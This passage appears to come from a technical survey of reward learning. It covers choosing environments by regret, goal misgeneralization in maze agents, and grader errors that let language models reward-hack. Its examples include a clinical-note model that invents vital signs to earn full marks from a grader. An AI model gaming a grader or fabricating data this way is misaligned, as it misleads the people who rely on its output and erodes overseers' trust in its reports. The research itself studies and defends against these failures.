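Villin and colleagues proved that, after their program's first phase of taking the environments in turn, worst-case regret across the menu falls roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of demonstrations. The rate then depends on how many independent directions of the reward the menu can reveal, not on how many environments it contains. A menu of 1,000 environments for a reward with six weights must contain many that reveal the same things, and the program can skip most of them. The first phase can still get longer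 as the menu grows.

A useful set of environments can be very small. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, generated 50 versions of each of two grid tasks and held out a fifth of them. They listed every inequality that feedback in the training environments could produce, then greedily selected environments until the selection covered the whole list. This took 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the task and type of feedback. The learned rewards had zero or nearly zero regret on the held-out grids.

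The same amount of randomly chosen feedback came from slightly more environments, between 5 and 15, but it covered only a small fraction of the inequalities and led to higher regret. So the number of environments can't explain the difference. The greedy method also chose the questions within each environment, and some of its advantage came from that choice. More importantly, its teacher knew the true reward and could calculate in advance what every question would reveal. The experiment shows that a small sufficient set exists, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward still has to find that set.

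### Limits on the choice of environments

The binary search requires an environment where the demonstrator can stay in any state forever or move directly to a reference state. A driving simulator can move cars and cones, but it can't hold a car in the middle of a lane change indefinitely. Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic for an observer to have such complete control over an environment.

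When only some environments are available for testing, parts of the reward may stay hidden however much feedback the observer collects. Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if a second environment allows comparisons between features that the first does not. In their example, two small grids contain the same two types of cell in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first. A tester who could use only one grid should therefore pick the first, even if the second looked more like where the agent would work.

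The theorem from Villin and colleagues includes a similar limit for environments outside the menu. More demonstrations reduce only part of the regret there. The rest comes from directions of the reward that no environment on the menu reveals, and only a better menu can reduce it.

Amin and colleagues also considered an observer who has a fixed environment but can choose the task rewards. The observer can still identify the reward if the available behaviours differ enough in every direction. This setup roughly resembles Mindermann and colleagues' method of asking many questions about one environment.

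Sometimes no choice of environments would help. Some variables, such as the weather or a stock price, change independently of everything else, including what the agent does. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can identify a completely general reward. A traveller may love sunshine, but her choice of ticket cannot change the weather, so it need not reveal how much she values sunshine.

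### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A binary search never returns to a range it has discarded. Suppose the demonstrator makes the wrong choice in the first task for the state with a true reward of 0.3. The observer concludes that the reward is below 0. The demonstrator then stays in all six remaining tasks, and the estimate ends up at about −0.008, an error of 0.31. Six identical answers might make an observer suspect the first one, but the algorithm has no step for revisiting it.

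Mistakes between nearly equal options do much less damage. In the fourth task, the threshold for the second state is −0.625 and its true reward is −0.62. If the demonstrator leaves when she should have stayed, the final estimate is still only 0.013 from the truth. The usual designer model predicts mostly mistakes of this kind. Repeating questions also helps if the mistakes are independent. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces an error rate of 10% to about 0.9%, but requires 35 tasks instead of seven. Repetition does not correct a consistent habit such as the one Booth and colleagues found in experts.

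An imperfect choice can still rule out rewards if the observer knows how far from the best choice it might be. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best. They keep every reward under which her behaviour is within that limit, then combine the evidence from several demonstrators.

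Suppose the traveller never loses more than 1 by choosing badly. If she buys the $8 day flight instead of the $6 night flight, the observer can rule out a night penalty of 0, because she would have lost 2. If she buys the night flight, the observer can rule out a penalty of 6, which would mean a loss of 4, but not a penalty of 3, which would mean a loss of only 1. If she always chose perfectly, buying the night flight would rule out both 3 and 6.

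Kim and colleagues proved that demonstrators can together reveal the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as they expose the faults of the wrong rewards. But the guarantee holds only if the limits are correct. If the traveller's penalty is really 0 and she carelessly buys the day flight, a limit of 1 eliminates her true reward.

Choosing these limits requires some model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model can fully capture this relationship. Villin and colleagues calculated the effect of one type of error, in which the demonstrator behaves as if her reward were slightly different from her true one. The regret of the learned reward then includes a part roughly proportional to the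 demonstrator's own regret, and more data does not remove it. The same analysis covers a demonstrator who is either more random or less random than the program assumes. The upper limit on the resulting error grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches add little error. The result does not cover people whose apparent goals change from one environment to the next.

### Learning from how often people choose

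A perfect demonstrator shows which option is better but not by how much. One who sometimes picks the worse option also reveals the size of the difference, provided that she does so less often when the difference is larger. Suppose a traveller repeatedly chooses between the $6 night flight and the $8 day flight, following the designer model with β = 1. If she buys the day flight 73% of the time, its advantage to her is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Since the day flight costs $2 more, her night penalty must be about 3, a number obtained from a single environment. The estimate needs many purchases, though. Even after 100, its margin of error would be about 0.4.

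*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that two environments can be enough for this kind of demonstrator. The proof assumes that the observer knows how random the demonstrator's choices are and has seen enough behaviour to know the probability of every action in every state. One environment generally is not enough, because the observer can't tell whether an action is attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. With 100 states and four actions, a reward that depends on both has 400 unknown values. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 unknown.

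A second environment with the same reward can distinguish the two explanations by changing where actions lead. Cao and colleagues gave a condition under which the two environments together determine the reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a test that a program can run. The test combines the transition probabilities of both environments into a matrix and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent equations it contains. With S states, the environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2S − 1.

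The environments don't have to differ much to pass the test. Rolland and colleagues used two versions of a 100-cell grid. Actions had random results 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. The pair passed, and the researchers' algorithm recovered the reward. They also found that changing only how much the demonstrator valued later rewards was sometimes enough.

Knowing the form of the reward can replace some of the evidence from environments. Rolland and colleagues studied a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes independently. With 400 states, the test required a rank of 799, but two environments reached only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments identified it exactly.

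All these results assume that the observer knows the states and, when the reward is a weighted sum, its features. If two situations count as the same state but the traveller values them differently, even a perfect binary search assigns them a single value. The observer also needs to know the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in these probabilities can change the rank, and they provide a stricter test for estimated probabilities.

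### Low regret without identifying the reward

A designer doesn't need to identify the reward to get low regret. Amin and colleagues point out that if the same task keeps returning, an agent can copy the first demonstration each time. The agent then has zero regret, even though infinitely many rewards fit what it has seen.

The same is true of much more varied sets of environments. If all fares are whole dollars and the traveller's penalty for a stop is exactly 5, night penalties of 3.2 and 3.7 lead to the same ticket on every possible trip. Further tests to distinguish them would waste her time unless airlines started charging fractions of a dollar.

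Rolland and colleagues found exactly when demonstrations in two environments are enough for a third, meaning that every reward that fits the first two leads to the best policy in the third. This happens if and only if a demonstration in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. They tested the idea in a grid where wind pushes the agent around and the agent cannot affect the wind. The reward was never fully identifiable, but after demonstrations under four wind patterns, further ones revealed nothing more about it, and the recovered reward produced the best policy under a new wind pattern.

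To use this test, a designer must know how actions work in the new environment. She can then check, without asking for another demonstration, whether her existing evidence is enough. The test fails if even one reward that fits the evidence leads to slightly worse behaviour in the new environment. A designer who can tolerate a small loss may be able to stop earlier, but she would need to estimate how large that loss could be.

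## Choosing environments by expected regret

A designer can get low regret without identifying the whole reward, so a program that maximises information gain may use her time on questions whose answers barely reduce regret. The program could instead look for the environment where its remaining uncertainty about the reward would cause the most regret. It cannot compute its actual regret there without the true reward, but it can compute the average regret over all the rewards it has not ruled out.

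### The same trip for a party of ten

In the second environment of the flight-booking example, the program chooses between a $6 night flight and an $8 day flight, and night penalties of 0, 3 and 6 are equally likely. If it buys the day flight, it has a regret of 2 when the penalty is 0 and no regret otherwise, an average of 2/3. If it buys the night flight, it has a regret of 1 when the penalty is 3, 4 when the penalty is 6, and none when the penalty is 0, an average of 5/3. The lowest achievable expected regret is therefore 2/3.

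Suppose the program books this trip for ten people with the same preferences. Every price and penalty is ten times as large, so the lowest expected regret rises to 20/3. With a perfect designer, the information gain is still 0.918 bits, because her choice is the same as before and rules out the same penalties.

A noisy designer's answer does depend on the size of the party, because the designer model that Mindermann and colleagues, among others, use makes mistakes rarer when their regret is larger. With β = 1, a single traveller with a penalty of 3 has a 16% chance of writing a reward that leads to the night flight, a mistake with a regret of 1. For the party, the same mistake has a regret of 10, and its probability falls to about 2 in 100,000. A larger regret increases the information gain only by making the answer more reliable, so the gain rises from 0.42 bits to a maximum of 0.918. With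 a party of 100, it would still be 0.918 bits, while the expected regret would be 200/3.

An environment can also be very informative when almost nothing is at stake. Consider a return trip with three options: two night flights for $12.00, one night flight and one day flight for $12.10, or two day flights for $18.00. The best option is the first if the penalty is 0, the second if it is 3, and the third if it is 6.

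| Environment | Information gain, perfect designer | Information gain, β = 1 | Lowest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 night or $8 day, one traveller | 0.918 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.67 |
| $6 night or $8 day, party of ten | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits | 6.67 |
| Return trip, one traveller | 1.585 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.07 |

A perfect designer's answer about the return trip would identify the penalty, but a program that bought the middle option would lose at most ten cents whatever the penalty was. With a perfect designer, information gain favours the return trip over the party's trip, although the return trip's expected regret is a hundredth as high. With a noisy designer, the ranking reverses because she often confuses options that differ by ten cents. But even with β = 1, the return trip has a higher information gain than the single traveller's original choice, which has ten times the expected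 regret.

Choosing the environment with the highest expected regret is not always better, though. After a perfect designer answers the question about the return trip, the program has zero regret on every trip, including the party's. If it asks about the party's trip instead, there is a 2/3 chance that penalties of 3 and 6 both remain possible, in which case it could still buy the wrong ticket on another trip. The expected regret in an environment is the most an answer could be worth in that environment alone. To count the benefits in other environments, the program would have to predict how each possible answer would change its regret everywhere people will use it. That would take much more planning, and the designer may not know what those environments are.

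### The maximin rule

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses expected regret to choose where an expert should demonstrate a task next. The Bayesian regret of a policy π in an environment M is its regret averaged over the belief:

BR(M, π) = Σ P(R) · [V(best policy under R) − V(π)]

The sum covers every candidate reward R, and V is the value of a policy in M according to that R. For each environment, the program finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret. It then picks the environment where this minimum regret is highest, which is why the rule is called maximin. The return trip scores only 0.07 because the minimum is taken over policies that can hedge between the candidate rewards.

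A policy's value is a linear function of the reward, so the best policy under the average reward also has the lowest Bayesian regret. In the flight example, the average night penalty is 3, so the night flight's total is 9 and the program buys the $8 day flight. To score an environment, the program therefore has to plan once with the average reward and once with each candidate reward.

The program can also use the rule to decide when to stop. If the highest score in a set of environments is zero, the average reward leads to optimal behaviour in all of them. Regret is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero under every candidate with positive probability, including the true reward if it is one of them. The guarantee does not cover a true reward that the belief rules out, or environments outside the set.

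Information gain can remain positive after regret has reached zero. Suppose the program has ruled out a night penalty of 0 and considers 3 and 6 equally likely. The $8 day flight is now certainly better than the $6 night flight. But a noisy designer would choose the night flight by mistake more often if her penalty were 3, so her answer would still provide 0.06 bits about her penalty, though it would not help the program choose between those two flights.

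The rule avoids unsolvable environments. If walls block off every goal in a maze, an expert can do no better than anyone else, so the regret is close to zero under every candidate reward. Villin and colleagues' program often selected such mazes because the expert's aimless wandering was informative. Scoring environments by regret would lose that information, but the expert would not have to demonstrate an impossible task.

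Unlike information gain, Bayesian regret depends on the scale of each candidate reward. If the program expressed one candidate in cents and the others in dollars, the best tickets under that candidate would stay the same, but it would contribute 100 times as much regret. In the flight example, the fare fixes the scale. In other tasks, someone has to choose a common scale, and the choice can change which environment scores highest. For the control tasks below, the researchers rescaled every estimated reward using its minimum and maximum before comparing losses.

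### Results in mazes and control tasks

The program described earlier, which found three hidden goals in three rounds, used the maximin rule. Each goal added 1 to the reward and each lava square subtracted 1, and the expert demonstrated two routes in every maze. The random mazes used for comparison, in which each free square had a 30% chance of getting an obstacle, failed to reveal all three goals even after more rounds.

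The researchers also compared the methods on five randomly generated problems with 50 states, using 500 test environments. The maximin rule led to lower losses throughout than choosing environments at random or using a single fixed environment. It also did slightly better in the original environment than learning from that environment alone.

For larger tasks, the researchers replaced the full belief with a few reward estimates, one from each environment the expert had already visited. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The program then chose the environment where its best overall estimate did worst compared with the separate ones. With five rounds and five candidate environments per choice, this required training about 70 policies. That is feasible with reinforcement learning, unlike the 32,000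 planning problems per round in He and Dragan's method, but a few estimates only crudely approximate the full belief.

Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and a separate set of 10 for testing. One task was a maze with continuous movement. The others used robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where the researchers varied gravity and the robots' bodies. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The multi-environment methods spread them over five environments, or ten in the maze, and always started with the original one. The table gives test-set scores with standard errors, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

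| Task | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | Original environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Random choice did at least as well in two of the four tasks, though both differences are small compared with the errors. Averaged over all four, using several random environments instead of one raised the test score from 36.5 to 50.5, and choosing them by regret raised it to 56.8, so most of the improvement came from using more than one environment. Choosing by regret had a larger advantage over random choice in the demonstration environments, where the program searched for high regret (62.8 against 49). That fits the theory, which gives no guarantee for environments outside the set.

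The test of the rule was also rather weak. In the robot tasks, the program considered only five randomly drawn environments at a time, so it had little to choose from. The researchers also found the reward inference unstable, which adds noise to every comparison. In the maze, though, the selection worked as intended. The researchers had included an environment where the agent could not move, and the program avoided it in all five runs.

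Two methods that imitate the expert without inferring a reward scored 110 and 130 on Swimmer's test set, but neither scored above 34 on any other task. When the same movements work in every environment, a designer may not need to learn a reward.

### Asking only about differences that matter

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two criteria for questions within a single environment. Their method, IDRL, looks for information, but only about which of the plausible policies is better. It works in three steps:

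1. It samples rewards from the belief and finds a good policy for each.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that provides the most information about that difference.

In their example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know, and it can make only four moves. Two routes could be best. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A program that tried to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

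Lindner and colleagues considered asking for information about which policy is optimal, but rejected this partly because it would give small differences the same importance as large ones. The second step of their method accounts for the size of the differences. If the values of one pair of tickets might differ by 10 and those of another pair by 1, the first difference is more uncertain, so the program asks about the first pair.

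In one test of IDRL, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, while a computer rated short clips of its movement. After 20 questions, the regret was 2.4 with IDRL, 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with questions chosen for information about the whole reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The other methods spread their questions about equally over the whole corridor, while IDRL's questions first covered the area near the start and then moved further along as the robot improved. IDRL found much better policies even though its estimate of the reward was not necessarily more accurate overall.

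IDRL's advantage was smaller on other tasks. In a simple driving task, it was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On eight standard robot tasks it learned faster on average, but in a few of them, including HalfCheetah, it did worse than asking random questions. IDRL also took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the other methods. Finding the candidate policies once at the start cut this to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but regret rose to 7.6 and 12, still lower than with the other methods.

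IDRL could be a poor choice for a reward that has to work in new environments. The food-collecting robot never learns whether its owner likes pears, which matters only if someone moves the pear within reach. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for policies that do well over a distribution of environments. The maximin rule comes closer to that goal because it would give a high score to an environment with a reachable pear if the owner's taste for pears might change the best route.

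### When the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal

Researchers use regret to find errors in a trained agent as well as in a reward function. These are different problems, because an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the earlier maze example, a mouse rewarded for reaching the cheese can learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues something other than what the reward specified.

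Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify environments, which they call levels, by whether they can expose a given wrong goal. An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best possible true reward. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Any maze where walls block off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn any true reward in it.

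Their first theorem restates the earlier result about the weakness of averages and adds a lower bound on the loss in deployment. Total rewards again lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a share a of the training environments and a larger share d of the deployment environments are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average, and a is no larger than ε, then some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal everywhere and loses more than d × C on average in deployment.

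The proof constructs the policy, which pursues the wrong goal optimally in every environment and, in the distinguishing ones, does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most a. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that ignores it loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each by ignoring it, its average loss is more than 0.72. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not that it will.

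The second theorem is the earlier guarantee, which applies when training brings the worst-case regret within ε of the lowest achievable. A policy that behaves optimally in every environment has zero regret, so the lowest achievable worst case is zero. The trained policy therefore has regret of at most ε in each environment, and average regret of at most ε over any mix of them. With ε = 0.02, the mouse's regret would be at most 0.02 in any maze, wherever the cheese was.

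This argument assumes that the agent can tell which environment it is in. If it can't, there may be no policy that is optimal in all of them, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much regret is unavoidable. The argument also assumes that training always finds the environments with the highest regret. If training finds only environments whose regret is within some margin of the highest, that margin adds to the possible loss.

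### Training where regret is highest

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, each 13 cells wide. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for dishes. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Only the chests earned a reward, but keys were scarce in most training mazes, so the mouse might learn to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the mouse almost entirely on distinguishing mazes.

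In the corner and key tasks, ordinary training on random mazes led to the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough. Longer training helped only a little. When 1 in 1,000 dish-task mazes was distinguishing, the mouse gradually learned the right goal after 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing mazes, even 1.5 billion steps of random training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

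The regret-based methods kept a collection of about 4,000 mazes where the agent's estimated regret was highest and used them for training. The simpler method added only randomly drawn mazes. A more advanced one also made small changes to mazes in its collection, such as moving a wall, and kept the new mazes if the regret was high. In the corner task, all these methods taught the mouse the right goal when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. When given the best possible score for each maze, the advanced method worked in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

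In realistic tasks, nobody knows the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest score the agent had ever achieved in that maze. In the key task, this made the advanced method worse than random training. Chests were much rarer in the distinguishing mazes, so the agent was unlikely to get a high score there by luck. Its best score so far was too low, which made the estimated regret too low, so the method left out the mazes the agent most needed.

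A method must also be able to generate the rare environments. When the random draw contained no distinguishing mazes, the advanced method could still teach the right goal if it could move the cheese, but not if it could change only walls and starting positions. Selecting mazes for low scores instead of high regret failed completely. In the corner task, the agents it trained performed badly even in ordinary mazes, and for most training mixes about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable.

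### When the reward is wrong in rare environments

All of these agents trained on a reward that was correct everywhere, including in the rare mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and warn that real rewards may be wrong in rare cases like these. Training where regret is highest would then reinforce the error.

Suppose a ticket-buying agent trains on the proxy that ignores whether a flight is at night, while the traveller's true night penalty is 3. The agent has learned to avoid night flights because nearly all the cheap flights in training happened to be in the daytime. When it buys an $8 day flight instead of a $6 night flight, it does what the traveller wants, so its true regret is zero, but its regret under the proxy is 2. The training method would therefore show it this choice repeatedly until it bought the night flight, which leaves the traveller worse off by 1. Random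 training might rarely have included this choice, and the agent might have kept avoiding night flights.

The maximin rule avoids this problem because it does not treat any one reward as correct. It picks an environment where the plausible rewards disagree about something important, and a person then says what to do there. A developer could combine the two methods by first asking a person about the rare environments and then training on them. For future work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly suggest treating the goal as uncertain in rare environments and finding ways to encourage safe behaviour anyway.

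### Environments written by language models

Regret can also guide the training of language models. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes environments and learns to solve them. Each environment is a short program that describes a task, responds to the solver's actions and calculates the reward. The model also writes a hint for each environment, such as the main idea behind a solution. *SPADE* estimates regret by comparing the solver's average reward over 16 attempts with the hint and 16 without it.

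The solver's score with the hint stands in for the best possible score, which is as hard to determine here as in the key task. A large gap between the scores with and without the hint means that the solver can do the task with help but not yet alone. A small gap can mean that the task is already easy, or that it is too hard even with the hint. The estimate fails if the hint misleads the solver. With models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the estimated regret was negative for long stretches, which is impossible for true regret, but it stayed positive with a 30-billion-parameter model.

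Regret makes up only 40% of the reward for writing environments. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the solver succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning.

| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| Fixed set, engineered by people | 53.0 |
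| Fixed set, written by the stronger model GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE with a different reward for the writer | 55.9 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without training the writer or a memory of past environments | 40.5 |

The different reward favoured environments where the solver's success was far above or below its recent average, so a trivial task could score as highly as an impossible one. Replacing it with the mixture of regret and difficulty added 2.4 points. The comparison does not test regret and difficulty separately, so regret's own contribution is unclear. Variety in the tasks also mattered. Without outside documents to draw on, the model at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the average score fell to 53.5.

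SPADE also improved the model's use of software tools, raising its score on one test of multi-step tasks from 62.0 to 75.9. The smaller models improved by 5.2 and 5.7 points on the eight-test average, even though their regret estimates were often negative. This suggests that the method does not need very accurate estimates, or that the difficulty score compensated for inaccurate ones.

These results show what the model can do, but not whether the rewards it trained on were right. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the solver ends up optimal in every valid environment without hints, but only according to that environment's reward code, which the same model writes. Automatic checks confirm that each program runs and, for tool-use tasks, that the solver can meet every success criterion. They don't confirm that meeting the criteria means doing the task well.

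A faulty reward could even make an environment look more useful. Liu and colleagues ask for hints that include the expected answer format. If the code rejects correct answers in any other format, the solver will fail without the hint and succeed with it. The estimated regret will be high, and the system will reward the model for writing an environment that can teach the solver only which answer format the grader accepts.

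## Finding rare errors in the graders of language models

The reward for training a language model often comes from a grader, such as a test suite that runs the model's code or a second language model that scores answers against written criteria. The grader is the proxy reward, and each task is an environment. A designer who wants to check the grader can choose which tasks to use and, for each task, which of the many possible outputs to score with both the grader and the true reward.

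The choice of outputs matters because a grader can misjudge an output that the untrained model writes only once in 10,000 attempts, even if it scores nearly all the others correctly. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so a rare output that the grader overrates can become common. Earning a high reward in this way, without doing the intended task, is called reward hacking.

The untrained model's behaviour is a poor guide to when this will happen. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. A model that exploited a loophole more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point of exploiting it in half its attempts. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task.

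### Label, recalibrate, optimise

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied how to spend a small number of expert labels on a grader before training a model on it. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Draw outputs from a chosen probability distribution, the query distribution, and have an expert give each one its true reward.
2. Use these labels to correct the grader, which they call recalibration.
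3. Train the model on the corrected grader.

The designer has to choose how to sample outputs for labelling, and a common choice is to use ordinary outputs from the current model. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead propose envelope sampling, which favours outputs that training might make common.

They assume that training has a simple effect. If the untrained model gives an output x the probability π(x), and the grader gives it the score f(x), the trained model gives it a probability proportional to

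π(x) · exp(β · f(x))

Here β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training favours high scores. In earlier formulas, β was a designer's reliability. The formula is exact if training finds the best trade-off between a high score and a penalty for moving away from the untrained model.

Suppose a model gives its one good output on 99% of attempts and each of 100 kinds of bad output on 0.01%. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the grader scores them 0 and +1. The grader looks accurate on ordinary samples because 99% of them are good. But with β = 5, training multiplies the weight of every bad output by e⁵, or about 148. The trained model produces a bad output 60% of the time.

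### Coverage and recalibration error

The central theorem limits the regret from training on the corrected grader:

Regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × recalibration error

Regret here includes the penalty for moving away from the untrained model. The recalibration error is the variance, under the query distribution, of the difference between the true reward and the corrected one. It is a variance because adding a constant to every score would not change the trained model.

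The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often a trained model might produce an output to how often the query distribution does. The models considered are those trained on the corrected reward, the true reward, or any mixture of the two. The proof shows that the regret equals β/2 times a weighted average of the remaining error's variance under these models, whereas the labels provide evidence about its variance under the query distribution. If a trained model produces some output 100 times as often as the query distribution does, an error on that output can count 100 times as much under that model.

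### The envelope distribution

A designer cannot calculate the coverage factor because it depends on the true reward, which is unknown. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a set of possible rewards and minimise the worst-case coverage factor. For each output, they find the highest probability that any model trained on a reward in the set would give it. These probabilities form the envelope, and dividing them by their sum gives the envelope distribution.

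The table shows a case with three outputs and two possible trained models.

| Output | Probability under the first model | Under the second | Height of the envelope | Envelope distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 |

If the designer labels samples from the first model and training leads to the second, the ratio for output C is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Under the envelope distribution, the height of every output is 1.7 times its probability, so the worst-case coverage factor is 1.7. No other distribution has a lower factor, because giving one output more probability means giving another less, which raises the second output's ratio above 1.7. The same argument works for any set of rewards, so the lowest possible factor is always the sum of the heights.

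For a language model, the set contains the rewards near the grader. Two numbers define what counts as near. The difference between a reward and the grader's score may have a variance of at most M² over the outputs of a model trained on the uncorrected grader, and its highest and lowest values may be at most S apart. If that model gives an output the probability s, the height of the envelope there is

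s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−βσ)), where σ is the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S.

This is the probability the output would have if the grader had underrated only that output, by as much as M and S allow. The only unknown is s, which a program can calculate from the language model's probabilities.

The program draws from the envelope distribution by rejection sampling. It trains a model on the uncorrected grader, samples an output from that model, and keeps the output with probability exp(−βS) × height/s, which is larger for rarer outputs. If it rejects the output, it samples another. Without the limit S, the method would be impractical because the envelope would spread almost evenly over an enormous number of unlikely texts.

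In the example with 100 kinds of bad output, M = 1 and S = 2 are large enough for the set to include the true reward. The envelope distribution is then almost uniform over all 101 outputs. Its worst-case coverage factor is about 100, compared with about 9,900 for ordinary samples. The program draws about 220 outputs for each one it keeps, but the expert labels only those it keeps.

Rejection sampling can be far too slow. In one simulation, it would have taken about 13 million draws per kept output. The alternative is to train a model to produce envelope samples directly by adding a bonus for rare outputs to its reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this training method only on problems small enough to list every output.

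### How many labels the example needs

Dandapanthula and colleagues also proved how many labels an example of this kind needs. They assume that a label corrects the grader on that exact output and nowhere else, so the expert has to see every kind of bad output. Let K be the number of kinds, ε their total probability under the untrained model, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. With K = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem has three parts:

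- With 2(K + 1) · ln(K/δ) envelope labels, or about 1,540, there is at least a 95% chance of correcting every kind.
- With up to (K/2ε) · ln(K/(8 ln(1/δ))) ordinary samples, or about 7,140, there is at least a 95% chance that 12 or more kinds remain uncorrected.
- With up to (K/2) · ln(K/(8 ln(1/δ))) labels, or about 71, the same failure occurs whatever the query distribution.

With twelve kinds uncorrected, the trained model would still produce a bad output at least 15% of the time if β = 5, and at least 96% of the time if β = 10. The second part is also cautious, because after 7,140 ordinary samples the expert would on average have missed about 49 of the 100 kinds, and would need about 76,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing them all. The third part is obvious with these numbers, because 71 labels cannot cover 100 kinds.

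The theorem requires enough optimisation pressure to expose the grader's errors:

β ≥ max{ (1/γ) · ln((1 − ε)/ε), ln(2K)/min(2M, S) }

Here γ is the margin by which the grader scores a bad output above the good one. The first term ensures that a model trained on the uncorrected grader produces bad outputs at least half the time. The second ensures that the envelope gives each kind enough probability. In the example, γ = 1 and the two terms are about 4.6 and 2.6, so β = 5 satisfies the condition. If β is much smaller, the guarantee for the envelope no longer holds, but the grader's errors also do less harm.

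### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, graded the notes for completeness and awarded up to two points for each of nine elements, including vital signs. A note could earn the points for vital signs with invented but plausible numbers. At one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other measurements. The grader gave it full marks.

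The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra label eight notes in place of a physician. A second model then compared the labels with the grader's scores and rewrote the grading criteria. The eight notes were ordinary samples in one version and envelope samples in the other. The table gives the average quality of the notes written after training, which GPT-5.6 Terra judged from 0 to 1, and the share of those notes that contained at least three invented measurements.

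| Training updates | Quality, ordinary labels | Quality, envelope labels | Three or more inventions, ordinary labels | Three or more inventions, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

After 32 updates, these figures could not show which grader was faulty. The original completeness grader would not have revealed the problem later either. After 128 updates, it gave a higher score to notes from the model trained with ordinary labels (0.875) than to notes from the model trained with envelope labels (0.852), even though the first model invented more.

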